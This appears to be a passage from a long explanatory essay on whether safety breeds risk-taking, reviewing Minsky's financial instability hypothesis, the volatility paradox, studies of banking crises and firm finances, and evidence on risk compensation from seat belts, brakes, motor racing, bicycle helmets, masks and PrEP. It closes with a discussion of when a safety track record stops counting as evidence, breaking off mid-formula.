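Minsky thought modern governments had made a repeat of the collapse of 1929 to 1933 much less likely. In a downturn, governments run larger deficits, which support profits, and they lend to institutions that nobody else will lend to. According to Tymoigne, Minsky thought an economy with free finance needs a government big enough to support incomes and keep asset prices from falling too far.

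People take more risk when they expect their losses to be limited, which economists call moral hazard. For example, a bank with 10 from its owners and 90 from its lenders might make a bet that is equally likely to gain or lose 20, so its average gain is zero. If the bet succeeds, the owners gain 20. If it fails, they lose their 10 and the lenders lose the other 10. On average, the owners gain 5 at the lenders' expense. Lenders who understood this would charge more interest or refuse to lend. But if they expect the government to repay them, they have no reason to do either, and the taxpayer bears the average loss of 5.

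Tymoigne adds that a rescue that comes too early lets the next expansion begin before borrowers have cleared their bad debts. The Levy Economics Institute goes further, describing crises that become more frequent and more severe until a great depression is possible again. That is a strong prediction to base on a handful of crises. Even if rescues encourage risk-taking, the resulting harm may be well below the benefit of the rescues, since letting the banks fail in the 1930s was harmful too.

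### Risk limits and the volatility paradox

Banks can also take more risk in calm times just by following their own safety rules. Many use value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, and try to keep it in proportion to their capital. Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, found that banks' leverage (their assets divided by their capital) tends to be high when value-at-risk is low.

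Suppose a bank may hold assets up to

capital ÷ (3 × volatility)

where volatility is the standard deviation of the returns on its assets, a measure of how much their prices swing. At a volatility of 5%, the bank may hold 1/0.15, or 6.7 times its capital, and a loss of 15% on its assets would ruin it. If volatility halves to 2.5%, the limit doubles to 13.3 times capital, and a loss of 7.5% is enough.

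Suppose a bank limits its assets so that a ruinous loss is always three standard deviations away. If volatility falls from 5% to 2.5%, the bank can double its assets without any increase in risk by its own measure, but a 7.5% loss is now enough to ruin it, where before it would have taken 15%. If volatility then returns to 5%, a 7.5% loss is only one and a half standard deviations away. If returns follow a bell curve, the chance of losing that much in a given period rises from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 15. The bank must also halve its assets at once under its rule, even if it has not yet lost anything. If other banks follow similar rules, they all sell into the same market, which makes prices swing more and tightens the limits again.

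This rule works badly because it treats volatility as external to the banks, when their own trading is partly responsible for it. Brunnermeier and Sannikov, in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, show that the problem can arise even when everyone understands the risks. In their model, experts run businesses more productively than households would, but have to borrow from households to do so. Random outside shocks change the value of the experts' assets. After a small loss, the experts rebuild their capital by paying themselves less. After a large one, they have to sell assets to households, who pay less because they can't use them as productively. The price falls, so the remaining experts lose more and sell in turn. These sales add to the volatility caused by the outside shocks.

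When the outside shocks are small, the experts choose thinner cushions, because holding capital back is costly. They know that a crisis is possible. But each of them ignores the damage that their own forced sales do to other people, just as a doctor has little reason to count the resistance that one more prescription adds. As a result, the self-generated volatility in a crisis stays almost the same however quiet the outside world becomes. Brunnermeier and Sannikov call this the volatility paradox, and it is clear in the figures from their main example:

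| Volatility of outside shocks | Highest self-generated volatility | Share of time with some assets in less productive hands |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.64% | 14.16% |
| 5% | 6.69% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 6.51% | 3.35% |
| 0.1% | 6.33% | 3.14% |

The last column is less paradoxical than the name suggests, because lower outside volatility does reduce the time spent in crisis. Cutting volatility from 10% to 1% reduces that time by about three-quarters. A further cut to 0.1% has almost no effect, because the experts' extra borrowing offsets nearly all of the benefit. The expected time until the next crisis also falls, from 26.4 to 3.1.

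Better tools for managing risk can have a similar effect. When the experts in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model can insure one another against losses that hit only one of them, each is safer for a given amount of debt. They respond by borrowing more, and the system as a whole becomes less stable. Making borrowing more expensive has the opposite effect. Brunnermeier and Sannikov favour rules that make banks build up capital in good times.

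All of this follows from assumptions, so it shows that Minsky's idea is coherent but doesn't show that real economies behave this way. It does remove one objection, that the theory depends on people being foolish.

### Do banking crises follow calm periods?

If calm breeds risk-taking, crises should be more common after unusually quiet years. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) tested this in *Learning from History*, using 3,700 country-years of stock-market data and a list of 259 banking crises. The data covered 60 countries for up to 211 years each, going back as far as 1800. They counted a crisis when one or more financial institutions closed, merged or passed into public ownership, or when the government gave large-scale help to an important one.

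They needed a definition of calm that would work across countries and centuries with very different markets. They measured each country's volatility in a given year as the standard deviation of its twelve monthly stock-market returns after inflation, then estimated a slow-moving trend using only the data available up to that year. Low volatility is the amount by which volatility falls below the trend, or zero if volatility is at or above it. For example, if the trend is 18% and this year's volatility is 15%, low volatility is 3 points. On average, volatility differed from its trend by about 3 points.

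They averaged this score over the previous five years and tested whether it predicted the start of a banking crisis. They controlled for income per head, inflation, changes in public debt, political institutions and recent crises. With these controls, the overall level of volatility did not predict crises, but volatility below its trend did. Each point below trend, sustained for five years, was associated with a rise of 1.01 percentage points in the chance of a crisis. This is a large effect, since a typical rich country has a banking crisis about once in 37 years, or a 2.7% chance each year.

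Danielsson and colleagues found an effect of 0.64 points when they used only the previous year, 0.68 with two years and 0.84 with ten. They suggest that it takes several years of calm to change people's expectations, but that after a long time calm stops seeming unusual and people no longer take excessive risks. The first suggestion fits Minsky well, but the second fits badly, because in his account people are most reckless once they think of calm as normal. The dip may only reflect the method, though, because the trend itself falls after ten quiet years.

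Low volatility was also a fairly good warning sign. When a year in which a crisis began was compared with one in which none did, low volatility correctly identified the crisis year as riskier about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a smaller set of countries that other economists had used to study credit booms, the figure was 80%, and combining low volatility with credit growth raised it to 85%. In *Low Risk as a Predictor of Financial Crises* (2018), the same three economists argue that regulators who wait for high volatility are warned only after the crisis has begun.

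Crises could follow calm periods without anyone having taken more risk in between, so Danielsson and colleagues ran two further tests on more recent data. The first covered lending to households and non-financial firms, as a share of national income, in 37 countries since the 1960s. The second covered the leverage of the financial sector in 31 countries since the 1980s. Both lending and leverage rose further above trend after long periods of low volatility. One more point of low volatility went with 0.73% more excess credit and 0.63% more excess leverage. Leverage rose even after they allowed for the growth in lending, so banks were probably holding less capital behind each asset as well as lending more.

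Several of the results are weaker. The paper finds no link between low volatility and crises from 1800 to 1913, which it attributes to the small part that stock markets then played in the economy. It also finds none among 24 mostly rich countries between 1967 and 2006, though there may have been too few crises to reveal one. Many of the 259 crises belong to the same international panics. When the crises are grouped into 48 episodes, volatility in the five years beforehand averages only about half a point below trend. That is more than chance would explain, but small compared with the usual swing of about 3 points.

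Limodio (2017), in *Discussion “Learning from History”*, a response to an earlier draft, asked whether low volatility predicts booms as well as crises. If it does, the extra growth in calm years may outweigh the damage from occasional crises, and a policy of making markets less calm would be a mistake. He also asked what causes low volatility. Easy credit, for example, might both steady the stock market and encourage reckless lending, so that calm would accompany the danger without causing it. Danielsson and colleagues found much the same result after controlling for interest rates and the amount of credit in the countries with data, but they could not control for causes that nobody had measured.

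Limodio also worried that using past crises to predict new ones, while adjusting separately for each region and decade, could bias the estimates. The published results hold up without either feature, so this matters less. The harder problem is that national totals don't show who took the extra risk or why. A bank that doubles its lending after five quiet years may have grown complacent, but it may instead have followed a value-at-risk rule, or a new law may have let it into the mortgage market.

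### Do firms drift from hedge to Ponzi?

Minsky's categories describe individual borrowers, so a more direct test is to follow borrowers over time. In *An empirical analysis of Minsky regimes in the US economy*, Davis, de Souza and Hernandez (2017) did this for listed nonfinancial US companies from 1970 to 2014. For each company and year, they compared incoming cash with the interest and debts due that year. They did not count new borrowing as incoming cash, or dividends, share buybacks and new investment as required payments, since a firm that borrows to buy back its own shares could have chosen to pay its interest.

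The share of Ponzi firms rose from 10.8% in 1970 to a peak of 36.1% in 2002, and was 31.6% in 2014. Nearly all of the rise came in the 1980s and 1990s. It happened across most industries, so the growth of technology companies does not explain it. At first sight, the rise looks like what Minsky predicted.

But the increase was almost entirely among small firms. In the smallest quarter of companies, the Ponzi share rose from 20.7% to 74.0%, while the largest quarter showed no trend. In every year, hedge and speculative firms held at least 90.6% of all assets. The small firms' difficulties also had little to do with debt, because most of these firms were losing money on their ordinary business. The share with negative cash flow from operations rose from about 18% in 1970 to about 68% by 2014. A biotechnology company with no product, plenty of shareholders' money in the bank and a small loan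 would count as Ponzi by this measure. If it fails, its shareholders lose most, and they are less likely than a bank to bring down anybody else.

Among small firms that became Ponzi in the early 1970s, half had been speculative the year before. By the early 2010s, fewer than a quarter had, and 71% had no classification for the previous year. Most of that 71% were being classified for the first time. Few of these later firms fit Minsky's story of a careful borrower who grows bolder over the good years. Investors had become willing to buy shares in companies that had never made a profit, which also loosened standards, but Minsky had in mind looser bank lending.

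Davis and colleagues then looked for the pattern over the business cycle and found hardly any. When the economy was stronger than its trend by a typical amount, a firm's chance of being Ponzi was about 0.45 percentage points lower, against an average of 17.5%. That result concerns the immediate effect of good and bad times on earnings. Their closest test of Minsky's claim about prosperity used average growth over the previous seven years. A typical increase in that growth was associated with a rise of only 0.65 points in the share of Ponzi firms later. After accounting for firm size, this fell to 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero, although another version of the test still found a small effect.

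They conclude that Minsky's process, if it operates, is a long wave lasting decades rather than a cycle repeating every few years. With 45 years of data, they could observe at most one such wave, which they acknowledge is not enough to confirm it. Davis (2025) extends the classification to 2024 in *The evolution of Minsky regimes in the U.S. nonfinancial corporate sector* and holds the same view. She attributes the rise to changing norms about which companies can raise money from shareholders, and says individual firms are not cycling through more and then less fragile states.

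There was no jump in Ponzi firms in 2008 either, even though journalists and central bankers called that crisis a "Minsky moment". One reason Davis and colleagues give is that the crisis began with mortgages and banks, which their data leave out. Another is that most large companies were speculative borrowers that relied on renewing short-term debt. When that market froze, the US Federal Reserve bought the debt itself, which may have prevented failures that would have supported the theory.

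### What Minsky's defenders reply

Earlier tests had also produced mixed results. Tymoigne, writing in 2006, mentions one that found no clear weakening in the finances of firms in the seven largest rich economies between 1971 and 1995. Another, on the 1920s, found weakening only in the most dynamic part of the corporate sector. He gives several reasons why such tests might fail to detect such weakening.

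Tymoigne's best point is that tests of Minsky's theory look at the wrong borrowers. The theory is about finance in general, and Minsky's study of the Great Depression concentrated on loans for buying shares, household mortgages, electricity holding companies and government debt. The crash of 2008, which came through mortgages and banks, has since made Tymoigne's objection more convincing. The objection also helps reconcile the two main bodies of evidence. Danielsson and colleagues found rising leverage in the financial sector and rising credit in the economy as a whole, while Davis and colleagues found little change among large non-financial companies. Both findings can be right if calm mainly affects banks and households.

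Tymoigne also objects to using the ratio of debt to shareholders' capital, because a firm can become fragile by switching to shorter loans without owing more. This objection is fair but does not apply to Davis and colleagues, who compared cash with payments, much as he recommended.

He also replies that fragility may not show up in the data because it lies in thinner margins rather than larger debts, that it may build up in a single institution, and that it may not appear at all if government spending is driving growth. Each of these could be true in a particular case, but together they allow a defender to explain away almost any negative result. The long-wave version is also hard to refute, because a process that takes half a century gives researchers very few chances to test it.

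Economists are still applying the theory to new data, and *The financial instability hypothesis almost 50 years later* (Rozmainsky, 2025) surveys the results. In many of the firm-level studies, low profits and high interest rates make a company more likely to become Ponzi. That is close to true by definition, as the airline's case showed. A real test of Minsky's theory would compare similar borrowers or lenders to see whether those who had lived through a longer calm chose thinner margins.

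Tymoigne recommends a practical method that Minsky called surprise analysis. A supervisor works out how small a fall in income or rise in interest rates would leave a borrower unable to pay, instead of waiting for the debt ratios to rise. The brewery's interest would exceed its income only if rates reached almost 17%. For the airline, the rate is just over 7%, about two points above what it was paying when its accounts showed every bill paid on time.

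## Do people take more risks when safety devices protect them?

Sometimes they do, but the extra risk rarely seems to cancel the device's whole benefit. The worry that it might is an old one. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter from a book on road safety, quotes an argument from around 1940 that better brakes shorten a car's stopping distance, but the driver soon learns the new distance and leaves only the same proportional margin as before. A bank that doubles its assets when volatility halves responds in much the same way.

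People who write about risk compensation may be making any of three claims:

- Some offset occurs, so a device saves fewer lives than engineers would predict.
- The offset is complete, and the device saves nobody on balance. Sam Peltzman claimed this in 1975 about US safety rules for new cars.
- People hold to a target level of risk. If a device takes them below it, they behave less carefully until they are back where they started. The psychologist Gerald Wilde called this risk homeostasis.

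Wilde's theory predicts that drivers will completely offset the benefit of every safety device that leaves their target level of risk unchanged. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), describe the theory as Peltzman's argument taken to an extreme. Evidence that drivers speed up a little supports only the claim that some offset occurs. Even a complete offset for one device could be a coincidence, because drivers weighing speed against danger may happen to cancel out its whole benefit.

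### The arithmetic of offset

Suppose a device would prevent 40 of every 100 deaths among car occupants if everyone drove as before. An offset of 25% means that riskier driving cancels a quarter of that benefit, so the device prevents 30 deaths instead of 40.

To see how much worse the driving has to get, let e be the share of deaths that the device prevents when driving doesn't change, and g the proportional rise in crashes. Then

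deaths afterwards = deaths before × (1 + g) × (1 − e)

Here e, the share of deaths the device would prevent if the number of crashes stayed the same, is 0.4. Deaths would fall only from 100 to 70 if crashes rose by 17%, and would not fall at all if crashes rose by e/(1 − e), or 67%. A device that prevented 10% of deaths would lose its whole benefit if crashes rose by 11%, but one that prevented 90% would lose it only if there were ten times as many crashes. A complete offset is therefore much more plausible for a weak device than for a strong one.

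Now add pedestrians, whom the device does not protect. Suppose that 20 of them die for every 100 occupants, and that crashes with pedestrians rise as fast as other crashes:

| | Occupant deaths | Pedestrian deaths | Total | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 100 | 20 | 120 | |
| Device, same driving | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0% |
| Device, 17% more crashes | 70 | 23 | 93 | 33% |
| Device, 50% more crashes | 90 | 30 | 120 | 100% |

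In the last row, the device saves no lives overall, but people in cars are still safer than without it. Their own safety record gives drivers no reason to slow down, because all the net harm falls on people outside the car.

### Peltzman's study and its critics

From 1966 the US government required new cars to have seat belts and other safety devices. These included an energy-absorbing steering column, a windscreen that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel, according to David Henderson, an economist writing for Econlib.

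Peltzman treated safety as something that drivers trade for other things they want, such as arriving sooner. The harm they would suffer in a crash is part of the price of driving fast, so if crashes become less deadly, the price falls and drivers "buy" more speed. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, credits Lester Lave and W. E. Weber with first making this argument in 1970. Henderson points out that it is an ordinary application of the law of demand, which says that people buy more of something when its price falls. A complete offset would require drivers to speed up so much that they suffer as much harm from crashes as before, and the law of demand doesn't imply that they will.

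In *Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman started from engineering studies which implied that road deaths would be 20% higher without the required safety devices, so the devices should have been preventing one death in six. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he recalls asking a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules and compare it with the actual rate. The assistant could find no benefit. The Fraser Institute's chapter *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result Peltzman was most confident of, that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate".

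Riskier driving was only part of his explanation. He also argued that some people would have bought safer cars anyway, so the engineers had credited the rules with lives that the market would have saved. His figures over time suggested that fewer occupants were dying, but that pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents were rising. The last row of the table shows this pattern. By the formula above, a 20% rise in crashes would have cancelled the predicted benefit. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a booklet from the same year, Peltzman (1975) made the behavioural claim more cautiously, calling the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

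Critics challenged Peltzman's statistics. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined different kinds of death and used poor stand-ins for the things he wanted to measure. Motorcycles were a particular problem because more motorcycling means more deaths outside cars, even if car drivers behave exactly as before. When Robertson accounted for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and dropped the misleading measures, he found, using Peltzman's own model, that regulation had reduced deaths. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed the equations and found them unstable, a serious problem because the whole result depends on predicting what would have happened without the rules. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, estimated the model again with richer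 data and found little or no offset.

Peltzman has since conceded much of this. In the interview he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He also says his critics accept that people respond, and that the argument is about how much. That describes most economists fairly, but in saying it he gives up the result that made the paper famous.

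US roads did become much safer. Deaths per 100 million miles fell by about a third, from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.17 in 2017, according to LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*. This does not show that Peltzman was wrong about the rules, because the rate was falling long before they were introduced. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, put the average fall at 3% a year from 1920 to 2010, with no further improvement since. Better roads, tougher policing and sturdier cars all contributed, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects. Robertson later estimated that federal and state policies had saved 5.8 million lives between 1968 and 2015. ISHN's *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths* reports that this was almost ten times an earlier government figure, and that another safety researcher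 thought it far too high.

The long decline is a bigger problem for Wilde's theory. At 3% a year for 90 years, the death rate per mile falls by about 94%, which is hard to explain if people keep adjusting their behavior to return to a fixed level of risk. A defender could reply that people now drive many more miles, so the risk per person has fallen by less, or that the level of risk people accept has changed. But if that level can change whenever the death rate does, the theory no longer predicts much.

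### What seat belt laws did

In December 1984, New York passed the first US law requiring people to wear seat belts, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had one. The states acted in different years, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Peltzman could not do this with national rules.

Cohen and Einav used yearly data on seat belt use and traffic deaths in every U.S. state from 1983 to 1997. They counted deaths inside cars separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Seat belts don't protect people outside the car, so if belts made drivers careless, deaths among those people should rise with belt use.

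People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths would rise together even if belts had no effect on driving. Cohen and Einav think this is why some earlier studies appeared to support Peltzman, including Garbacz's later ones, although his 1985 study had found very little offset. To avoid this problem, they used only the changes in belt use that the new laws had produced. This works as long as states did not introduce other safety measures at the same time.

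Cohen and Einav estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year, and that raising use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000, far fewer than the government's figure of 5,536. They found no significant change in deaths among people outside cars. When they repeated the simple comparison of belt use and deaths, higher belt use again appeared to harm people outside cars, but this effect disappeared once they allowed for the reason people buckle up.

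*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced the main results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. Weaker laws, which let police fine only drivers they had stopped for something else, had smaller and less certain effects. Deaths outside cars again did not change in the main analysis. However, in most versions of the analysis that gave more weight to populous states, these deaths rose after a state moved from the weaker kind of law to the stronger, so the main analysis may have missed a small response.

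The benefit also grew with time. In one of their analyses, occupant deaths were 5% lower in the year a strong law took effect and almost 9% lower after four years or more. If drivers had gradually responded to the protection by driving faster, the benefit should have shrunk, although rising belt use could have hidden some of the decline.

Maheshri and Winston's interpretation of the seat belt evidence is more favorable to Peltzman. Crash tests and studies of police accident reports suggest that belts cut deaths by 40 to 60%, while comparisons between states suggest a figure closer to 10%. Maheshri and Winston argue that the larger estimates are too high because those methods only consider what happens once there is a crash, and so ignore how drivers' behavior made the crash more or less likely.

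Much of that gap, however, arises because a law doesn't get everyone to wear a belt. One series of crash tests found that a belt cuts the wearer's risk by 45%. Before the laws, about 30% of people in an average state wore one, and Cohen and Einav estimate that a strong law added 22 percentage points. If the crash-test figure is right and driving doesn't change, occupant deaths should then fall by about 11%. Anderson and colleagues found a smaller fall of 5 to 9%, but that difference is much smaller than the one between 45% and 10%.

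Even the remaining shortfall may have little to do with reckless driving. Cautious people are the most likely to obey a belt law, and they already had fewer crashes. If riskier driving did explain the whole shortfall, crashes would have to rise by about 5% to turn an 11% fall in deaths inside cars into a 7% one. About 35,000 people a year were dying inside US cars at the time and 5,000 outside them, so that would mean about 2,450 fewer deaths inside and 250 more outside. A 5% rise in pedestrian deaths could easily go unnoticed in state figures. The seat belt studies are therefore good evidence against a complete offset but weak evidence against a modest one.

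### Brakes and racing cars

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. They did very well on test tracks. In the early 1980s, researchers in Munich tried them in ordinary traffic, in a trial described in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. The researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without the new brakes, so that careful drivers could not choose the safer cars. The trial tested Wilde's theory, which implied that the brakes would not improve safety in the long run because they did not change how much risk drivers would accept.

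The two groups crashed at about the same rate overall from 1981 to 1983, but in different ways. In 1985 and 1986 the researchers studied how the drivers accelerated and behaved, and what they thought about the brakes. They identified six ways drivers compensated, such as paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in some conditions.

This is the best single piece of evidence for a complete offset in ordinary traffic. But taxi drivers who hurry can fit in more fares, so they gain more from the extra risk than most people do. The net effect can also be zero without any compensation. In the United States too, NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, reported that a rise in single-vehicle crashes almost completely cancelled the advantage of anti-lock brakes. Drivers may have been going faster, or they may have swerved in emergencies as they always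 had, but in cars that now responded to the steering and so left the road. Some drivers may have used the brakes badly. TRL, a British transport laboratory, found more accidents among older men and women in cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew how the system worked, and suggested that some drivers may not be able to press the pedal hard enough.

Some direct evidence also points to compensation. Henderson mentions studies in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely. Maheshri and Winston cite their own 2006 work with Fred Mannering, in which riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefit of both anti-lock brakes and early airbags.

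Motor racing makes it easier to isolate how drivers respond to safety devices. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) explains that economists like NASCAR, the main American stock car series, because the cars are similar, the drivers are all highly skilled, the races mostly take place in the dry and the safety equipment is compulsory. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used race and accident records from 1972 to 1993 and found that drivers took more risks as the cars became safer. Jayski's *Study* (2007), an article on a racing news site, reports that accidents rose but total injuries still fell, so the extra risk-taking offset only part of the safety benefit. Nesbit predicted that a new and safer model, the Car of Tomorrow, would increase the number of crashes even after drivers had got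 used to it.

Later research suggests that he was right but that the increase was small. Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014), an economics blog, describes a study by Andrew Maness of 662 races between 1994 and 2013. Together, the Car of Tomorrow, softer track barriers and a device that restrains the driver's head and neck increased the number of wrecked cars by 3.6%. Maness also found that a 10% improvement in driver safety made competitors up to 3.8% more reckless. If crashes rise by the same percentage as recklessness, harm to drivers still falls by 6.6%, so the extra recklessness cancels about a third of the benefit.

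The head-and-neck device is also an example of risk shifting to other people. Pope and Tollison (2010) found in *Rubbin' Is Racin'* that after NASCAR made the device compulsory, serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but accidents on the track became more frequent and the danger to spectators and pit crews increased.

The estimate for Formula One is worse. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. That estimate can't be very precise, because one racing series has few casualties over eleven years. Drivers' offsetting behavior in racing is also probably near the upper end of what to expect, since saving two seconds can win a race but makes no difference to a commuter.

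### The argument over bicycle helmets

In 2001 the geographer John Adams and Mayer Hillman criticized a review that recommended compulsory bicycle helmets. They accepted that a helmet helps in a crash, but objected that the reviewers had ignored how cyclists might behave once they felt protected. They called the evidence for risk compensation overwhelming in general, but admitted that it was limited for helmets. They also pointed to ice hockey and American football, where some players used their protective equipment to play more violently.

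They also noted that after Australia made helmets compulsory, cycling fell by about twice as much as hospital admissions for cyclists' head injuries. If admissions fell by 15% and cycling by 30%, for example, the risk per ride would have risen by about a fifth. People may have ridden less safely, or those who gave up cycling may have been the slow and occasional cyclists who had seldom been hurt.

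The reviewers replied that Adams and Hillman were relying on theory and selected examples. Thompson (2002), in *Risk compensation theory should be subject to systematic reviews*, called for researchers to decide in advance which studies would count and then examine all of them. The reviewers said they would accept risk compensation if it passed that test. Adams and Hillman thought the test was unworkable, because one search had found more than 54,000 publications on road injury prevention, most of them poor. They suggested discarding every study that dismissed risk compensation without considering it. Thompson's argument was stronger, because removing only one side's studies will favour the other side whatever the truth is.

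*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018), a systematic review, found 23 studies with relevant data. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three were mixed and two supported it. In ten studies, people with helmets behaved more safely than people without, for example by drinking less before riding or obeying more traffic signals.

The count of eighteen to two overstates the case against Adams. Most of the studies compared people who chose to wear helmets with people who did not, and careful people are more likely to choose one. Helmet wearers could ride a little faster because of the helmet and still be safer than cyclists without one. Several studies were not about cycling, including one in which schoolchildren answered questions about smoking, bullying and skipping school.

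The two supportive studies are no better, and both came from the same laboratory. In one, drivers left less room when they overtook a cyclist who was wearing a helmet, but the only cyclist was the researcher himself, and the study measured the drivers' behaviour rather than the cyclist's. In the other, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (2016), Gamble and Walker fitted an eye tracker to either a helmet or a baseball cap and asked people wearing one or the other to play a computer game in which they inflated a balloon without bursting it. Those in the helmet took more risks. The helmet gave them no protection in the game, so they were not trading protection for a reward. If the effect is real, it is not the behaviour Peltzman described.

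Only three studies measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet. In one of them, 35 people in Oslo rode 400 metres downhill. Regular helmet wearers rode more slowly without a helmet, while the others rode at the same speed either way. The researchers saw this as support for risk compensation, but Esmaeilikia and colleagues count it as evidence against it, arguing that people becoming more careful without a helmet doesn't show that wearing one makes anyone careless.

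That seems too strict. If a cyclist is faster with a helmet than without, the helmet affects speed, whichever ride came first. The difference could come from recklessness or just from discomfort at riding without a familiar helmet. A later Norwegian experiment provides better evidence. The order of the rides was randomised, and people who did not normally wear a helmet had time to get used to one, yet their speed still did not depend on whether they wore it. For new wearers, the people a helmet law would affect most, there is little sign that riskier riding offsets the helmet's protection.

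### Masks and HIV drugs

Health researchers have debated the same question about protection against infection. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) found that people come closer to someone wearing a mask against COVID-19, but that this offsets at most part of the mask's protection. As in the study of overtaking drivers, one person wears the protection and another responds to it.

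The same paper distinguishes risk compensation from Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis more sharply than most of the road safety literature. Compensation concerns the actual chance of harm, whereas homeostasis concerns the risk people perceive. Someone who overestimates a mask's protection could stand so close to others that they are in more danger than before, while feeling just as safe. So even if Wilde were right about perceived risk, a device that people don't notice could still save lives.

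Drugs that prevent HIV infection, known as PrEP, have raised the fear that people who take them will stop using condoms. *Give PrEP a chance* argues that risk compensation is the wrong way to think about this, partly because people confuse it with disinhibition, in which someone who is drunk, for example, no longer cares about the danger. A person on PrEP who decides that condoms are less necessary has judged the risk, perhaps correctly.

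Whether riskier behaviour offsets the drug's protection depends on which harm one measures. Someone who takes the drug reliably and stops using condoms remains well protected against HIV but loses some protection against syphilis. A trial that counted only HIV infections would miss the increased risk of syphilis, while one that counted only condom use would show a large change in behaviour but not that the drug was working.

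### When the offset is large

James Hedlund, a road safety researcher whom both sides of the helmet dispute quoted, proposed that people compensate for a safety measure only if they know it is there, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behaviour and they are free to do so. In practice, they must feel the protection, benefit from taking more risk and control how much they take. If any of these conditions is missing, extra risk-taking should offset little of the protection.

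Drivers can feel good brakes every time they slow down on a wet road, so they soon learn what risks they can take with them. They learn almost nothing about an energy-absorbing steering column unless they crash. Seat belts are in between, because drivers know the belt is on but rarely experience its effect. Racing drivers crash far more often than commuters, which may be why they respond even to a device that helps only in a crash.

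Of the three conditions, reward probably best explains why the results differ so much. Taxi drivers, racing drivers and hockey players show the clearest responses, and all of them gain from taking more risk. Adams and Hillman thought cyclists met all of Hedlund's conditions, yet helmets seem to change cyclists' behaviour very little, possibly because the speed of most bicycle journeys depends more on hills, traffic and fatigue than on fear of a head injury.

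Control is the condition that regulators can most easily change. Hedlund noted that some sports responded to rougher play by tightening the rules, which let players keep their equipment but took away some of their freedom to exploit it. A speed limiter would similarly restrict how much faster people could drive in a car with better brakes.

People also regain their caution much faster than an antibiotic regains its power to kill bacteria. Henderson describes driving at 65 to 70 miles an hour when his daughter, who was about seven, asked to undo her seat belt to reach a book. He slowed to 55 and watched the road more closely until she had the book.

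## When does a good safety record stop being evidence of safety?

Most people who follow a proven practice could not explain why it works, but they are usually right to follow it. A surgeon who ties a knot the way her teachers did benefits from thousands of operations in which that knot held. Those operations are evidence even against dangers nobody has thought of, because a common fault would have turned up by now. A new knot may look better in theory, but most of its faults will show up only in use.

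The warrant for a practice, meaning the reasons and evidence that justify relying on it, can therefore consist largely of its track record. A track record is enough only if the future resembles the past in the respects that matter. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell (1912) described a man who feeds a chicken every day until he wrings its neck. Russell noted that repetition alone makes animals and people expect more of the same. The example is also close to reflexive erosion, though his point doesn't require this, because each meal fattens the chicken and so brings its slaughter nearer.

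Philosophers disagree about why past experience is a guide to the future. One answer listed in *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction* is that reasoning from experience is part of being reasonable. People can choose a drug or a brake without settling this. In practice, they need to know which conditions the safety record depended on and whether those conditions still hold.

When conditions change, engineers who test self-driving cars must decide how much the old safety record still counts. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, complain that assessors tend either to reuse old evidence in full or to discard it all. In their worked example, a car has driven in a city through autumn and winter without a failure, and the assessors are 90% confident that spring and summer are no more dangerous. Where the assessors' beliefs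 leave room for doubt, the paper's method assumes the worst. Driving is counted in scenarios, or episodes of traffic, and under these assumptions 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones. Each further winter scenario adds less evidence, because winter driving cannot remove the doubt about whether safety in winter predicts safety in summer.

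The seasons would have changed without the car, and the assessors had reason to think the change was for the better. In reflexive erosion, the practice itself makes the conditions worse, so old evidence should count for even less. Official standards are little help here. ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, recognises arguments that a part is "proven in use", but *CUBICS* (2026) points out that the standard does not prescribe how to make one for a machine-learning component whose performance changes over time.

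### The rule of three

Suppose a practice fails with the same probability p each time, and one use has no effect on another. The chance of no failures in n uses is

(1 − p)ⁿ

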